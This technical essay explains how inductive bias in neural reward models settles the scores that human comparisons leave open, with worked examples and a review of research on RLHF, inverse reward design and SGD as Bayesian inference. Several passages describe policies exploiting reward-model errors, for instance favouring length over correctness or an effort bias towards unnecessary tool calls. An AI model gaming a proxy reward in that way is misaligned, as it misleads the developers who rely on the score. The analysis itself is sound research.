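# How neural networks' inductive biases act as the implicit prior of learned reward models

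## What comparisons teach a reward model and what they leave open

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models train reward models on human comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the network until the marked response tends to get the higher score. Developers then use the scores in place of human judgment where asking a person every time would be too expensive. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed reward modeling as a general research programme at DeepMind. A model would learn from user feedback what to achieve, and reinforcement learning would work out how to achieve it. This approach depends on a network learning a user's intentions accurately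 enough, and the paper listed poor performance outside the training distribution among the known difficulties. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), developers now use reward models to pick the best of several answers, filter machine-written training data and supply the training signal in reinforcement learning.

Any set of comparisons covers a tiny part of the prompts and responses that a reward model may have to score, yet the network returns a number for all of them. Many scoring functions fit the comparisons equally well but give different scores to inputs unlike any in the data. Inductive bias is whatever in the learning procedure leads it to one of these functions rather than another. It comes from the network's architecture, its pretrained starting point and the details of training. In Bayesian statistics,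 a prior distribution specified before seeing the data also settles what the data leave open. Inductive bias is in this sense a prior, but an implicit one because nobody writes it down.

### From comparisons to an optimized policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built an influential version of the pipeline to train a language model to write good short summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled summaries from several sources, paid people to pick the better of two, and collected 64,832 of these comparisons. Their reward model started as a language model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. They added a layer with random initial weights that outputs one number, then trained the result on the comparisons. A reward model built this way therefore begins with nearly everything its base model learned from ordinary text.

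*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the method to a wide range of instructions. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so the labels are noisy.

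Developers can put the finished reward model to work without further training. In best-of-n selection they draw n responses from the policy (the language model whose outputs receive the scores) and keep the one with the highest score. Alternatively they train the policy by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring responses, and the usual objective is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

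Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the initial policy. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, in units called nats, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs from drifting too far from those on which they had trained the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as a typical part of the method, because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

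### What the loss determines

The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that people prefer response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

For a pair in which people preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), and training minimizes its average over all pairs. Suppose that two responses score 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a predicted probability of 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73. More generally, take any function C(x) of the prompt alone and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). Then

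r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + C(x) − r(x, y⁻) − C(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

and the loss does not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is a proxy and cannot serve as an absolute measuring device.

Developers usually set the free constant by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its contractors' demonstrations. This shift sets one overall level but not the separate constant C(x) for each prompt x. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to take the median or minimum of several reward models' scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two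 scores in every training pair, which pulls the pair's midpoint towards zero.

C(x) is harmless for many purposes. Best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels, and in reinforcement learning it adds the same total to every policy's reward. It does matter when comparing scores across prompts or rejecting every response below a fixed threshold.

The loss also leaves the reward undetermined on responses outside the training pairs, a larger freedom that no convention removes. Let g(x, y) be a function that equals zero on every response in the training pairs and takes any values elsewhere. The reward r + g has the same training loss as r, but it can reverse the order of two responses that no annotator compared. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons determine the scores of a fixed list of items up to one constant, provided that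 they link the whole list together. It adds that a reward model has no fixed list, since nearly every response is new, so its scores are meaningfully comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. For example, a data set that compares poems only with poems and programs only with programs does not determine how a poem's score should compare with a program's. A real network cannot represent every possible g, and training does not reach all those that it can represent. A reward model can generalize only because of these restrictions, which come from its inductive bias rather than from the annotators.

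### Optimization changes the inputs

Using a reward model to choose or train on responses causes distribution shift (a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is used on), because both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favour whatever scores highest, including responses too rare to appear among the comparisons. In most other uses of machine learning, the shift has an outside cause, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or customers changing their habits.

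This can happen quickly. Suppose that one in a thousand responses from the starting policy has an odd feature that no preference pair contains, and that the reward model scores those responses above all others. Best-of-64 returns one whenever it appears among the 64 draws, which happens about 6 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent. The KL divergence between best-of-n and the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, so for n = 64 it cannot exceed 3.2 nats. Reinforcement learning can raise the frequency of the odd responses from one in a thousand to one in ten, leaving the policy otherwise unchanged, with a divergence of only about 0.37 nats. KL divergence is an average over everything the policy produces, so a small value is compatible with a hundredfold increase in something rare.

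Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give a formal account in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their setting, annotators compare responses from the starting policy, and the fitted reward model approximates human preferences on that policy's outputs as well as its class of functions allows. After some updates, the policy produces different outputs, and a different function in the class would usually approximate human preferences best on them. The gap between the two functions may remain even with unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses. The argument requires that no function in the class match human preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption. With finite data, the ambiguity described in the previous section also applies, since the comparisons may barely constrain the score of an output that the starting policy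 almost never gives.

The KL penalty slows the drift, but it measures distance from the starting policy, not from the responses annotators compared. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that those responses generally come from a source other than the starting policy. In that case, the reward model may be scoring unfamiliar inputs before optimization begins.

### Writing the prior down

Bayesian statistics offers a different way to handle a reward that the evidence does not determine. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to hand-written reward functions that leave something out. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, crossing dirt where possible and going around grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps with dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which was not on her maps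 and which her reward does not penalize.

Their proposal is to treat the reward she wrote as evidence about the reward she wanted. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features of the robot's path, with one weight for each kind of terrain. Call the weights she wrote v, the weights she truly wanted w, and the training environment M. Let f(v) be the feature totals that the robot collects on average when it optimizes v in M. The model assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in M by her true standards:

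P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·f(u)) du

In this formula β stands for how good a designer she is, and Z(w) adds up the same quantity over all the weights u that she might have written. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) · P(w)

The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. No path in M crosses lava, so the lava total is zero for every u, and the lava weight appears in neither exp(β w·f(v)) nor Z(w). The likelihood therefore does not depend on the lava weight. The same is true of the weight on any feature present in a constant amount c, because it multiplies numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(β · weight · c), which cancels much as C(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is exactly its prior. If the prior links them, what the robot learns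 about grass can shift its estimate for lava, but only through the link that somebody wrote into the prior.

The designer at least obtains an explicit range of possible rewards. Some of the still plausible weights make lava disastrous, and others make it harmless or even attractive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior and had the robot plan for the worst case among them. This robot crossed lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even in a harder version of the task that provided no lava indicator, only 50-dimensional raw observations.

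One drawback of the method is that a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold. The rewards in these experiments were linear, and the inference can succeed only if the prior gives some weight to a function close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also starts from a prior over true rewards that someone has to supply. A prior also can't make up for missing evidence. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related negative result for human comparisons. An annotator's choice may reflect the quality of the two responses, how closely the annotator attended to the difference, or a default lean towards one of them. If these leans are unrestricted, any assignment of rewards can reproduce the observed choice frequencies exactly, so neither a Bayesian prior, nor a larger network, nor more labels of the same kind can by itself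 recover the right one. An explicit prior does make it possible to tell which parts of the answer came from the evidence and which came from the person who wrote the prior.

### A chat-trained reward model and a long autonomous task

An ordinary reward model comes with no such record. One of the lava experiments included a simple analogue, a linear regression that the designer fitted to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target and that was then used to value lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the resulting values arbitrary, and to the designer they were, but the regression still assigned each lava cell one definite number. A neural reward model does the same with an unfamiliar response, and the question is why training produces that number rather than another.

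A developer might train a reward model on chat answers and then use it to score an agent, a language model that works through a long task by itself, calling tools, running into errors and trying again. The InstructGPT comparisons are an example of chat data. Open-ended generation made up 45.6 percent of the prompts from users, open question answering 12.4 percent, brainstorming 11.2 percent and chat 8.4 percent, and none of the ten categories was tool use. Both answers in every such pair contain zero tool calls. If the reward were a weighted sum of features, the weight on the number of tool calls would cancel out of every comparison, and a Bayesian's posterior for it would equal the prior. A network has no single weight for tool calls, but the comparisons also give it no evidence about whether twenty calls are better than two. They may well have taught it to prefer thorough answers to curt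 ones. Whether it then scores a pointless search as thorough depends on how training extended that preference to tool use.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available scalar reward models on pairs of agent trajectories, which are complete records of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. On average, the models picked the better trajectory 53 to 69 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. One model reached 75 percent on recovery from errors, where the record contains explicit error messages, and was about as accurate there as the best general language model prompted as a judge. On pairs that tested refusal of a harmful request, the six models scored 49 to 59 percent, though there were only 51 such pairs, so each one moves the figure by two points. Accuracy also fell as trajectories grew longer. Wang and colleagues describe a recurring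 "effort bias", a preference for agents that make unnecessary tool calls over agents that answer directly.

These figures do not isolate the effect of missing comparisons. The prompted judges also had trouble, which suggests that the task itself is hard, and the effort bias is a qualitative observation about evaluators in general. But the results are consistent with other work. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) regard the lack of reliable reward models for tool use as a core limitation of the field, and Liu and colleagues conclude that many existing reward models, especially scalar ones, generalize poorly to unfamiliar domains and formats.

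The developer has a trajectory with a score of, say, 3.1 and no margin of error. They need to know how much of that score comes from the base model's pretraining, how much from the way the network computes its output, and how much from the comparisons. Before training a policy to increase the score, they also need a test that would reveal if the comparisons have little bearing on it. If so, the developer must decide whether to collect new comparisons, change the base model, train several reward models and see how much they disagree, or stop using the score for this kind of task.

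## In what sense training supplies a prior

Two features and one kind of comparison are enough to show how training settles a score that the data leave open. Suppose that a reward model adds up a response's correctness c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its length l:

r = w₁c + w₂l

In every training pair, the correct response is one unit longer than the wrong one, and annotators choose it 73.1 percent of the time. The score difference in every pair is w₁ + w₂, and σ(1) = 0.731, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest wherever w₁ + w₂ = 1. This condition holds for (1, 0), which rewards only correctness, for (0, 1), which rewards only length, and for (5, −4), which penalizes length heavily.

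Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight by a small step to lower the loss. The slope of the average loss in each weight is σ(w₁ + w₂) − 0.731 times the pair's difference in that weight's feature. Both differences equal 1, so two weights that start at zero rise together and stop at (0.5, 0.5). Correctness and length each supply half of the score difference, although no annotator said how to divide it.

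Suppose the network represents length on a scale three times as large, so that the second weight multiplies 3l. The responses, the annotators and the loss stay the same, but the condition for the best fit becomes w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The slope for w₂ is now three times the slope for w₁, so the weights grow in the ratio 1 to 3 and training stops at (0.1, 0.3). Length supplies 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the score difference, and correctness supplies 0.1.

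The two models have the same loss on every pair of the training kind, but the scale of a feature inside the network makes them differ on a pair in which the correct answer is one unit shorter than the wrong one. The first model gives a score difference of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it predicts that people would prefer the correct answer 50 percent of the time. The second gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and since σ(−0.8) = 0.31, it predicts only 31 percent.

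A Bayesian could start from the same rescaled features and give w₁ and w₂ independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Plenty of comparisons would then tell the Bayesian that w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. The quantity of interest is w₁ − 3w₂. Before the data, both combinations have variance 1 + 9 = 10, and their covariance is 1 − 9 = −8. The standard formula for conditioning one Gaussian variable on another gives

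mean = (−8/10) × 1 = −0.8, variance = 10 − (−8)²/10 = 3.6

The standard deviation is about 1.9, so the Bayesian still gives the correct, shorter answer about a one in three chance of deserving the higher score. The trained network outputs the same −0.8 without any measure of uncertainty.

### Minimum norm and the Gaussian prior

Gradient descent and the Gaussian prior agree on −0.8 because both select the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Each gradient step is a linear combination of the feature differences in the training pairs, so gradient descent from zero can only reach weights that are also such combinations, and exactly one of these fits the data. Any other fit adds a vector that leaves the predicted reward differences on the training pairs unchanged. That vector is perpendicular to all the feature differences, and therefore to the first solution, so by Pythagoras's theorem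 adding it makes the weight vector longer. Gradient descent therefore finds the minimum-norm solution, which is also the most probable fit under the Gaussian prior because the prior's density is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2).

Gradient descent goes to (0.1, 0.3) every time, but the prior need not favour that vector by much. Its squared length is 0.1, compared with 1 for pure correctness, (1, 0), so it is only about 1.6 times as probable under the prior.

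If training starts at weights w₀ other than zero, the same argument shows that it finds the solution nearest to w₀, which corresponds to a prior centred on w₀. If the rescaled example starts at (0, 0.2), which slightly favours length, training ends at (0.04, 0.32), and length supplies 0.96 of the difference. A reward model starts from a base model that already has very many such biases.

The result requires a score that is linear in the weights and a loss that reaches its minimum at finite weights. The second condition fails if some weights rank every training pair correctly, because scaling those weights up always lowers the loss. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on models of financial time series, describes the classical result for this case: the direction of the weights approaches the one that separates the classes with the widest margin. In the rescaled example that direction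 is still (1, 3), so the score difference on the unfamiliar pair stays at −0.8 times the difference on the training pairs. Further training therefore makes the model more confident about the unfamiliar pair, although it has no evidence about it. When the training difference has grown to 5, the unfamiliar one has reached −4, and the model gives the correct, shorter answer less than a 2 percent chance.

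### Gaussian processes and the tangent kernel

Two theories extend this picture from two weights to a whole network, and both assume infinitely wide layers. A randomly initialized network's score is a sum of many small contributions from the neurons in its last hidden layer. As the layers widen, the scores of any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so the distribution over score functions becomes a Gaussian process. Its kernel K gives the covariance of two inputs' scores across random networks, and so determines how much evidence about one input changes the expected score of another.

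For a reward model it is convenient to let K give the covariance between the score differences of two pairs. Suppose that the score difference on a training pair is known to be d. The prediction for a new pair is then

mean = K(new, train) / K(train, train) × d

variance = K(new, new) − K(new, train)² / K(train, train)

The two-weight example used these formulas, with K(new, train) equal to −8 and the other two values equal to 10. With many training pairs, matrices replace the fractions. If K(new, train) is zero for every training pair, the comparisons have no effect on the prediction, just as maps without lava could not change the prior on the lava weight. The formulas assume the differences are known exactly, but preference labels are noisy choices, so in practice the calculation needs an approximation.

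The Gaussian process describes Bayesian inference over random networks, whereas the neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent. The idea is to replace the network by its straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + ∇r(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇r(x; θ₀) now acts as a fixed list of features, and the kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. The approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps, and the minimum-norm argument applies to the change in the weights.

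Neither the Gaussian process assumptions nor the tangent kernel assumptions describe a real reward model well. The Gaussian process assumes independent random weights, but a base model's weights come from long training. One can compute a tangent kernel at pretrained weights, but it predicts the result of fine-tuning only if fine-tuning hardly changes the gradients.

The approximation fails when a network learns features, meaning that training changes which inputs the network treats as alike. Suppose the network in the example instead passes each feature through two weights in succession, so that the score is u₁v₁c + u₂v₂(3l), and all four weights start at 0.1. The slope for each weight is now proportional to the other weight in its pair, so the pair that has grown more also grows faster. When the training difference reaches 1, length supplies 0.97 of it and correctness 0.03, and the score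 difference on the unfamiliar pair is −0.94. The tangent kernel at the starting weights predicts −0.79. If the weights start at 0.01 instead, length supplies more than 0.99. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports a general result of this type for linear convolutional networks with L layers, in which training acts like a penalty on the 2/L norm. With two layers, this norm is the sum of absolute values, and penalizing it tends to concentrate the weight on a few components.

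*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a true reward that depends on a d-dimensional input through a single hidden direction. Most earlier theory of reward learning assumed a linear reward over fixed, known features. Here a two-layer network has to learn the direction, and the paper proves that a constant fraction of its randomly initialized neurons become aligned with it. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and numerical reward labels rather than comparisons. Even so, it describes a network in which the similarity between inputs depends on the labels, which a kernel fixed before training can't represent.

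### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

Outside these limits, researchers have asked whether ordinary training finds functions about as often as Bayesian inference would. One argument starts from the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which arises because SGD estimates each step from a small random batch of data. With a constant step size, SGD moves to an optimum and then bounces around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to choose SGD's settings so that the bouncing approximates a Bayesian posterior near that optimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) adds that for SGD to behave like a standard posterior sampler more generally, the noise would have to be the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. The rescaled example violates this condition because every batch gives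 a gradient along (1, 3). SGD therefore never moves in the perpendicular direction (3, −1), where all the posterior's remaining uncertainty lies.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two procedures by their results. They defined a function f by the labels that a network gives to a fixed set of test inputs, and P(f) as the probability that a randomly initialized network computes f. Conditioning on a training set S gives

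P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The counterpart, P_SGD(f | S), is the share of training runs that end at f.

In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers a million times to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 digits for training and 100 for testing. About 10³⁰ labellings of the test digits are possible. They approximated P_B with a million samples from the corresponding Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Bayesian draws. Agreement was similar, though often looser, with other architectures, with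 several variants of SGD, and on film reviews. The tangent kernel did less well, missing functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs.

This is good evidence that the prior of an untrained network can predict the result of training, but the conditions were favourable. The tasks had two classes, the test sets had at most 100 items, and the test sets contained the same kind of digits as the training sets, so the experiment did not measure behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The labels were also clean. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels, the functions that both methods found covered 99.3 percent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 percent of the SGD runs, and the average test error was 13.4 percent for SGD against 5.8 percent for the Bayesian draws. Annotators often disagree, so preference data may well be closer to the noisy case.

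A more direct challenge came from an experiment without the Gaussian-process approximation. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew network weights at random until they had 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. This "guess and check" procedure samples the posterior exactly. These networks averaged about 83 percent accuracy on test images, while networks trained by SGD from a standard initialization averaged 96.3 percent. Earlier work had found the two methods about equal, which Peleg and Hein attributed to starting weights so large that SGD virtually stopped learning early. Widening the networks improved SGD's accuracy but had little effect on random sampling, while adding depth hurt both, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture.

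Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved results of this kind for matrix factorization, a simplified network trained to reconstruct a matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. They measured error on sums perpendicular to those in the training data, much as the correct, shorter answer tests the direction that the comparisons leave open. As width increases, guess and check becomes no better than drawing a network without looking at the data. The entries of a very wide random factorization behave like independent Gaussian variables, so knowing some sums gives no information about sums perpendicular to them. Known results show that gradient descent can still succeed in these wide networks. As depth increases, guess and check improves until it is perfect. The width theorem covers activations such as tanh but not the ReLU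 activation used in the other experiments, and the depth theorem covers only linear networks.

The amount of data may explain part of the conflict. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks with binary weights reach each combination of training and test accuracy. This let them study ten-class image problems with 30, 300 and 600 training examples, far too many for guess and check. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. If the same holds for reward models, the untrained network's prior should predict the learned reward fairly well where comparisons are dense. The optimizer should matter more where comparisons are sparse, which is where developers most need to predict the reward.

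Nobody can run the direct test on a language model, because the chance of drawing a matching network at random is too small. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the chance of drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They think the strong claim, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is likely false for real networks. They endorse a weaker claim, that training reaches a region of low loss with a probability proportional to its share of the prior but does not sample correctly within it. None of this work tested a pretrained network fine-tuned on comparisons, so the correspondence is still a hypothesis for reward models.

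### Inductive bias edges

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) models the prior of a reward model that starts from a pretrained base as a "hypothesis distribution" over the reward functions that fine-tuning the base model could produce. An inductive bias edge connects two responses if their rewards under this distribution have mutual information above some threshold, so that knowing one reward narrows down the other. These edges exist before any human comparison and may reflect, for instance, similarity of meaning in the base model's representations. Each comparison then adds an edge between the two responses that an annotator judged.

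To estimate the reward difference between two responses that nobody compared, Qiu and colleagues follow a path of edges from one response to the other. An inductive bias edge represents the expectation that its two responses have equal rewards, and a human edge represents the measured difference. Each edge also has a variance, and under the paper's assumptions the variances along a path add up. They use the path with the smallest total variance and treat a trained reward model as making approximately the best possible inferences from this network.

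The scheme can be applied to the rescaled example, where the prior variance of the score difference is 1 between two answers that differ only in correctness and 9 between two that differ only in length. The lowest-variance path from the wrong, long answer to the correct, short one therefore goes through the correct, long answer and then across the human comparison to the wrong, short answer. If the comparison is exact, this path gives a difference of −1 with a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4. The correct, short answer gets a low score because the wrong, short answer has one. Full Bayesian inference gave a difference of −0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.9. The results differ because the scheme ignores all other paths and treats the two inductive bias edges as independent, when both depend on the same weight w₁. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption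 is an approximation.

The scheme shows that a score for an uncompared response depends on a chain of assumed similarities. A response connected only by weak edges should have a large variance, regardless of the single score the network gives it. However, the paper assumes the edges rather than measuring them. Its experiments tested a method derived from the theory, which collects comparisons between responses that branch from shared beginnings. Policies trained with the resulting reward models won 65 percent of comparisons on average against policies trained the usual way, with GPT-4 as the judge. This result supports the data-collection method more than any particular set of edges.

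### How far the analogy holds

The case for calling inductive bias a prior is that it predicts which of several equally good fits training will choose. Bayes' rule makes this claim precise. If f and g both fit the data S, then

P_B(f | S) / P_B(g | S) = P(f) / P(g)

and the ratio is the same for every S that both functions fit. Training supplies a prior in the strict sense if one fixed P gives the right ratios whatever the data. Linear models meet a version of this standard. The digit experiments come close to it on clean labels, and a network that learns features has no obvious reason to meet it, since its labels reshape the similarities on which its extrapolation depends.

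A single trained network also lacks the spread of a posterior, though in the linear example many runs would restore it. If the starting weights were drawn from the unit Gaussian instead of set to zero, training would change only their component along (1, 3), and the results of many runs would scatter around −0.8 with a standard deviation of exactly 1.9. This is the reasoning for treating an ensemble of reward models as an approximate posterior, but reward models built on the same base model do not start from independent draws.

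Another difference is that the designer in inverse reward design could look up the prior on lava and change it. A developer who dislikes a reward model's assumptions about tool calls can only alter the base model, the architecture, the data or the training method and observe the result. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that developers should choose optimizers for the biases they introduce, as they already do with architectures. That would give developers some control over the bias, but they still couldn't directly specify a belief about a particular kind of response.

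The result of training also depends on the method of calculation and the order of the evidence, whereas a Bayesian's answer depends on neither. Each step on a nonlinear network starts from the weights the last batch produced, so the same comparisons in a different order can produce a different function. The optimizer matters even in the linear example. Adam, a common alternative to plain SGD, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. This cancels the factor of 3, so the two weights grow equally and training stops at (0.25, 0.25). The unfamiliar pair then gets a score difference of −0.5 instead of −0.8, with the same training loss. *Same Error, Different Function* describes the same situation in financial data, where the optimizer determined which function training selected even when test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

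One could treat the optimizer as part of the prior. The digit experiments give some support for this, because Adam and three other optimizers all roughly matched the Bayesian probabilities and differed from one another only in detail. However, the test items were similar to the training data, which is where differences between optimizers should be smallest. For someone building a reward model, the word "prior" is useful for predicting what training will tend to produce, but it is a poor guide to how certain the result is. It also has to refer to the whole training recipe, because the architecture alone does not determine what training produces.

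### Simplicity can favour the rule or the proxy

Much of this work describes neural networks' prior as a preference for simple functions. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so a learner that gave them all equal probability would nearly always pick a complicated one that fits the data by accident. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) finds that the prior of a suitable network counteracts this growth by giving simple functions far more probability. On an optimistic reading, this helps a reward model learn what annotators meant. "Prefer correct answers" is one rule that explains choices about arithmetic, history and code, while superficial cues would need exceptions for each.

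The pessimistic reading is that length, confident wording and tidy formatting are simpler still. Counting words takes less computation than checking a proof, so when length and correctness are correlated, a preference for simplicity favours counting words. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) gives evidence from small networks. On artificial data, plain gradient descent learned a straight boundary between two classes, while Adam learned a curved one closer to the best possible. Adam also did better on data sets with spurious correlations, where a simple cue predicts the label in training but fails later. Scherlis and Belrose discuss the opposite pattern, that adaptive optimizers such as Adam often generalize worse than SGD, and suggest that these methods partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions. In both accounts Adam weakens that preference, and whether this helps depends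 on whether the simple function is the right one.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) draws a similar conclusion about architectures. Random networks tend towards a level of complexity set by their architecture, and they generalize well when this level matches that of the target function. The popular ReLU networks tend towards low complexity, which suits many tasks but not all. Pakman and colleagues add that how well a network generalizes depends on the test inputs as well as the training set. A preference for long answers, for example, generalizes well to new pairs in which the correct answer is longer.

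In the worked example, a feature is simple if it takes little weight to use. With length on the larger scale, relying on length alone takes a weight of 1/3 and relying on correctness alone takes a weight of 1, so training leans towards length. If the base model instead represented correctness on the larger scale, the same procedure would score the correct, shorter answer 0.8 higher than the other answer, giving it a 69 percent chance of being preferred. Training favours small weights in both cases, so whether it leans towards the intended rule or the proxy depends on which feature the base model represents on the larger scale.

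More comparisons can remove the training procedure's influence on which weights are learned. Suppose we add pairs in which the correct answer is the shorter one, and annotators again choose the correct answer 73.1 percent of the time. In the rescaled example, this adds the condition w₁ − 3w₂ = 1 to the earlier w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, and only the weights (1, 0) satisfy both. With enough such pairs to average out the noise in the labels, any scale and either optimizer give the same weights, provided training runs to convergence.

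## What reward scores do far from the training data

The two-weight model of correctness and length is linear, so each extra unit of length changes its score by the same amount at any length. A neural network's score may not change so uniformly. As responses become less like the training data, the score could keep rising, level off, or keep following whichever cue was easiest to learn from the comparisons. Researchers have found all of these patterns, mostly in small networks and image classifiers. How much a policy can gain by moving away from the training data depends on which pattern applies to its reward model.

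### Linear growth

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a score with two such units that depends on a single quantity t:

f(t) = 2 ReLU(t − 1) − 1.5 ReLU(t − 2)

The score is zero up to t = 1, rises with slope 2 until t = 2, and rises with slope 0.5 after that. Both units stay active at every t above 2, so f(t) = 2(t − 1) − 1.5(t − 2) = 0.5t + 1 throughout that range. If the training data end at t = 3, the score there is 2.5, and it continues along the same line to 6 at t = 10 and 51 at t = 100.

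Every ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along any ray, but this could happen very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it tends to happen close to the training data. They proved that the slope of a two-layer network along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof assumes squared loss and an infinitely wide network whose training follows the tangent kernel. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variation in predictions along such rays outside the training range.

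Linear extrapolation is correct only if the true function is also linear along rays from the origin. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. They also extrapolated poorly on linear targets when the training inputs left out some directions, for instance when one coordinate never varied. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network recovers a linear target if it has enough training inputs and they cover every direction from the origin. They suggest that missing directions explain some of the harm from spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, the data lack some combinations of animal and background. Similarly, if the better answer is always the longer one, preference pairs lack some combinations of quality and length.

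The activation function also affects extrapolation. Networks with tanh units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated a tanh target well but not other functions. Here the architecture acts directly as a prior because it fixes the function's shape where there are no data.

In their 2018 proposal for reward modeling, Leike and colleagues noted that with piecewise linear units, the estimated reward could go to positive or negative infinity as inputs become more extreme. A policy trained on such a reward could always gain by producing more extreme inputs.

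### The bound from normalization

This concern does not directly apply to a typical transformer, because a transformer usually normalizes its last hidden state (the vector it has computed by the end of the text) before the final layer. The following bound is derived from that architecture, not from experiments.

Let z be the last hidden state before normalization, a vector of d numbers. RMS normalization, a common method, divides z by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The reward model then takes a weighted sum and adds a constant b. If v denotes the weights of the final layer with the gains multiplied in, the score is

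r = v · u + b, where u = √d · z / ‖z‖

The vector u always has length √d, whatever the input. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits a dot product to the product of the two lengths, so

|r − b| ≤ ‖v‖ · ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ √d

The same bound holds for layer normalization, the main alternative, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and may add a fixed vector. The subtraction leaves the length of u at √d, and the fixed vector only changes b.

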